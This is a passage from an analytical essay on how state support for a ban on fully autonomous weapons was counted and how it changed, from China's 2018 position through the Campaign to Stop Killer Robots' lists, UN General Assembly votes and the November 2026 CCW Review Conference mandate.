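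The stronger reason for leaving China out is its definition of these weapons, which the footnote did not mention. China's five characteristics describe a small and perhaps empty part of the category that the Campaign had in mind. If China wanted to ban only those weapons, it was not calling for a ban on even the use of fully autonomous weapons, as the Campaign used the term. A count of 25, with China in a separate note, would have been more accurate.

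In fairness, the Campaign had to decide within hours, and the Chinese delegation had just used the words "ban" and "fully autonomous". The case for revising the entry grew stronger over the next few years, as China further explained its position and stopped calling for a ban so plainly.

### China's position after April 2018

At the General Assembly that October, China asked for "new international rules and norms developed through negotiations" on military uses of artificial intelligence, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). The request was broader than the April proposal but did not include a prohibition. Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Pakistan and Peru repeated their calls for a ban at the same session.

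Human Rights Watch found in August 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a treaty since April 2018. It kept China on its list of states that had called for a ban, and thought it "unsurprising" that a country so advanced in pursuing the weapons had limited its call to their use.

China returned to the idea of a protocol in a working paper for the GGE that distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons systems from acceptable ones (China, 2022). It defined unacceptable systems by the five characteristics it had listed in 2018, in nearly the same words, but now described the list as "not limited to" those five. China wrote that the international community "could consider following the example" of the blinding-laser protocol for weapons with all five characteristics. This is weaker than a desire to negotiate and conclude a protocol, and it applies only to weapons that meet the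 narrow definition.

China's division of weapons into two classes resembled an approach that many other governments were coming to favour. Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, has since described "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations" as common ground among states. The resemblance is mostly in form, because China would class so few weapons as unacceptable. The recallable drone, for instance, would not have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

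In December 2023 China abstained when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and did not call for a ban.

In late 2025 China submitted another paper to the CCW, *Working paper* (2025), most of which concerns landmines and conventional weapons in general. In its one paragraph on military AI, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and supported further talks in the GGE to make "substantive progress as soon as possible". It mentioned neither a ban on the weapons nor a new protocol. Elsewhere it urged states to keep to consensus and to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs", and nearly all of these positions would be acceptable to a government opposed to any treaty.

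Diplomats did not name China among the states they blamed when the November 2026 conference put the matter off until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, cites a Politico report that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. China's absence from that list is weak evidence that it supported such rules, since a state content with more discussion had little need to object while Russia was blocking negotiations.

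## From 26 to 30, and then to a different count, 2018 to 2026

When the GGE met again in August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Eighty-eight states took part. According to Human Rights Watch's *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban*, five of them strongly opposed any new treaty: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They suggested that states explore the possible humanitarian "benefits" of the weapons instead. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to defeat the proposal. The idea of a political declaration also failed, and the group could agree only to recommend more talks.

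Stop Killer Robots reported that a majority of states had called for a legally binding instrument. A majority of the 88 states would be at least 45, but in May the group had named only 32 that wanted new law. To reach a majority, it presumably counted members of blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement, which it refused to do for the ban list.

### The last four additions

El Salvador and Morocco called for a ban on 22 November 2018, during the week of the CCW's annual meeting, bringing the list to 28. Jordan became the 29th state on 21 August 2019 and Namibia the 30th on 24 October 2019. Morocco had been speaking on the subject since 2013 and Jordan since 2016. El Salvador had first spoken on it less than a month before its call, and Namibia's call was its first recorded statement on the subject. None of the four belonged to the European Union or NATO, so Austria remained the only EU member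 on the list.

The total was still 30 when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reissued its "Country Views" paper on 11 March 2020. That edition lists Namibia among the states calling for a ban but omits it from the states that had ever spoken, the same slip the Campaign made with Uganda two years earlier.

Meanwhile, the Campaign's list of opponents shrank from twelve states to eight. Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden were listed in November 2018 but were no longer on it by October 2019. Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States remained.

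The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also changed its description of the list, which may account for some of the fall. In 2018 it listed states that "do not support negotiating a new treaty", and a year later it listed those that had expressed "firm opposition" to one. A government that only thought a treaty was premature would fit the first description better than the second. None of the four states that left the list had called for a ban.

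### Why the ban list stopped at 30

The ban list probably stopped because the Campaign began asking for a different treaty. In late 2019 it outlined one that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require human control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a similar combination in May 2021. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed a version that would ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them under human control.

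In 2018, the Campaign would probably have wanted to ban a drone that hunts enemy radars. Under a two-part treaty, an army might be allowed to use that drone if a commander limited the area and length of its flight and knew which radars were there. The same drone would be illegal if it were programmed to look for people, however closely its operator watched it.

Between March 2020 and December 2021, the Campaign and its allies changed what they counted. By December 2021, UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, was citing 66 countries that had explicitly called for a new legally binding instrument. New Zealand had just joined them.

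It is harder to say when most states came to favour a two-part treaty, because a state can ask for a binding instrument without saying what it should contain. The Non-Aligned Movement asked for "prohibitions and regulations" as early as March 2018. Support for the idea seems to have spread among governments more widely between 2021 and 2023.

The new measure also suited the Campaign. Its ban list had gained only four states in the two years after April 2018, and many of the governments still outside it opposed any treaty. Others, such as South Africa, preferred regulation, so they could count as supporters of new law but not of a ban. The treaty the Campaign wanted had changed, so a list of calls for a ban would have been a poor guide to support for it. A sceptic could still say, with some justification, that the Campaign changed the question to get a bigger number.

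### What the later totals measure

Most of the later figures come from Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's monitoring team. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives two totals for early September 2026, 130 states and 76 states. Human Rights Watch (2023) had counted at least 90 supporters of a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, apparently also counts states that were open to a binding protocol but had not committed to one.

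| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 26 | States that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| October 2019 | 30 | The same |
| December 2021 | 67 | States that had explicitly called for a new legally binding instrument, including New Zealand |
| May 2023 | At least 90 | States that had expressed support for a legally binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 130 | States that had expressed general support for one since the team began monitoring |
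| September 2026 | 76 | States willing to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the GGE's draft text |
| November 2026 | 98 | States supporting, or open to, a binding protocol at the Review Conference |

Only the first two rows measure the same thing. The later totals don't show that the group of 26 grew, because a state can support a binding instrument, or talks about one, without wanting to ban fully autonomous weapons.

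Some of the 76 had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument, as Automated Decision Research acknowledges, so they are not simply the most committed of the 130. The 76 were willing to negotiate on a text whose legal status the GGE had deliberately left open. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

In its count of 76, the monitoring team also accepted joint and group statements, including those of the African Group. The Campaign had not accepted such statements for its ban list. If it had, the Non-Aligned Movement's March 2018 paper alone would have given it about 125 supporters of a binding instrument.

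The count of 76 still reflects some real growth in support. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, and the total reached 46 by the end of the year. Another 30 countries joined during the two GGE sessions of 2026.

### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Every UN member has a vote there and none has a veto.

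| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

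The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, with slightly different totals. In December 2024 it adopted that year's resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

The number of votes in favour hardly changed over the four years, while the request became considerably stronger. In 2024 states approved consultations, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* welcomed as the first to include all states. They took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended. That autumn's resolution did not provide for any more. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish for negotiations. The 2026 resolution did call for negotiations, but on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty.

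A vote in favour was therefore much weaker than a call for a ban. Of the eight states that the Campaign still listed as firm opponents in 2020, only Israel, Russia and the United States voted against the 2026 resolution. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Belarus and North Korea cast the other two of the five votes against it. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

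Only 24 of the original 26 states can vote in the General Assembly, because the Holy See and the State of Palestine are observers. None of the 24 voted against the resolution in October 2026, and none seems to have opposed the earlier ones. A few may have abstained, as China did in 2023, or not voted. Nine states abstained in October 2026, but Løvold does not name them, and another 16 UN members did not vote.

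China dropped its call for a ban, but no other state among the 26 has clearly turned against a treaty. Ten of the 26 sponsored the 2025 resolution: Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, the State of Palestine and Venezuela. None of the four states later added to the ban list sponsored it. At the GGE's March 2026 session, Austria, Pakistan and Brazil were among the five countries that spoke most often. Algeria, Djibouti and Uganda belong to the African Group, which in September 2026 called the GGE's text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

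These are signs of support for a treaty, but not necessarily for the ban the 26 had called for. A government that had quietly dropped its demand for a ban could have done everything described in the previous paragraph.

### What the expert group produced

A majority at the CCW's 2021 Review Conference wanted to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing them. Two years later, states agreed that the GGE should draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not oblige them to negotiate a protocol. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from one session to the next.

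The GGE adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The report describes what lethal autonomous weapons systems are, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. States had argued over all three points in 2018.

But Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version does not mention ethical considerations or whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. References to design and development also disappeared. Without them, the text was closer in scope to the ban on use China had proposed in 2018 than to the full ban the Campaign had wanted.

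### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Four of the seven were among the original 26, and Belgium was on the Campaign's list of opponents in 2018. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a tight schedule of 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting that year. The proposal left open which weapons the protocol would prohibit or restrict.

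Peru, another of the 26, offered more time. Its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference committee responsible for the subject, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. The draft provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the two-year plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records the changes to the text almost hour by hour. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a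 term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.

The majority then gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

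The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the next two years. The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Campaigners concentrated on the loss of the word "negotiate", but the more serious losses in Geneva were the commitment to a protocol and the reference to prohibitions. "Elaborate" is not necessarily the weaker verb in UN practice. At Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and adopted the finished treaty in 2024, though that committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention.

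Officials were more positive than the campaigners. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quotes her as admitting that the glass could be "half full or half empty". The mandate still allows a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and the mandate gives neither much reason to concede.

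Several of the 26 were prominent that week. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise and told delegates "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Pakistan had said the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Egypt, which had called for a ban in 2014 but never ratified the CCW, protested against the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations. Its delegation shouted at the conference chair, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

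### The opponents in 2018 and 2026

Israel, Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in both 2018 and 2026. Diplomats told the Guardian that in 2026 Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. But the United States also proposed taking five years and remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom still resisted a binding commitment, and Japan had joined them. Belgium had switched to supporting one. Press accounts of the conference do not name Australia, Spain or Sweden among the states that resisted.

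Britain, France and Germany now accepted negotiations, as long as the legal form stayed open. In 2018 Britain and France had rejected any move to negotiate new law, and France and Germany had offered a political declaration instead. The evidence for the change is strongest for France and Germany, which joined some 50 states on 22 October 2026 in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to another Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Britain did not join them. After the conference, the Guardian listed all three among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. These reports are hard to reconcile fully, but a government can agree to negotiate and still hope the result will not bind it.
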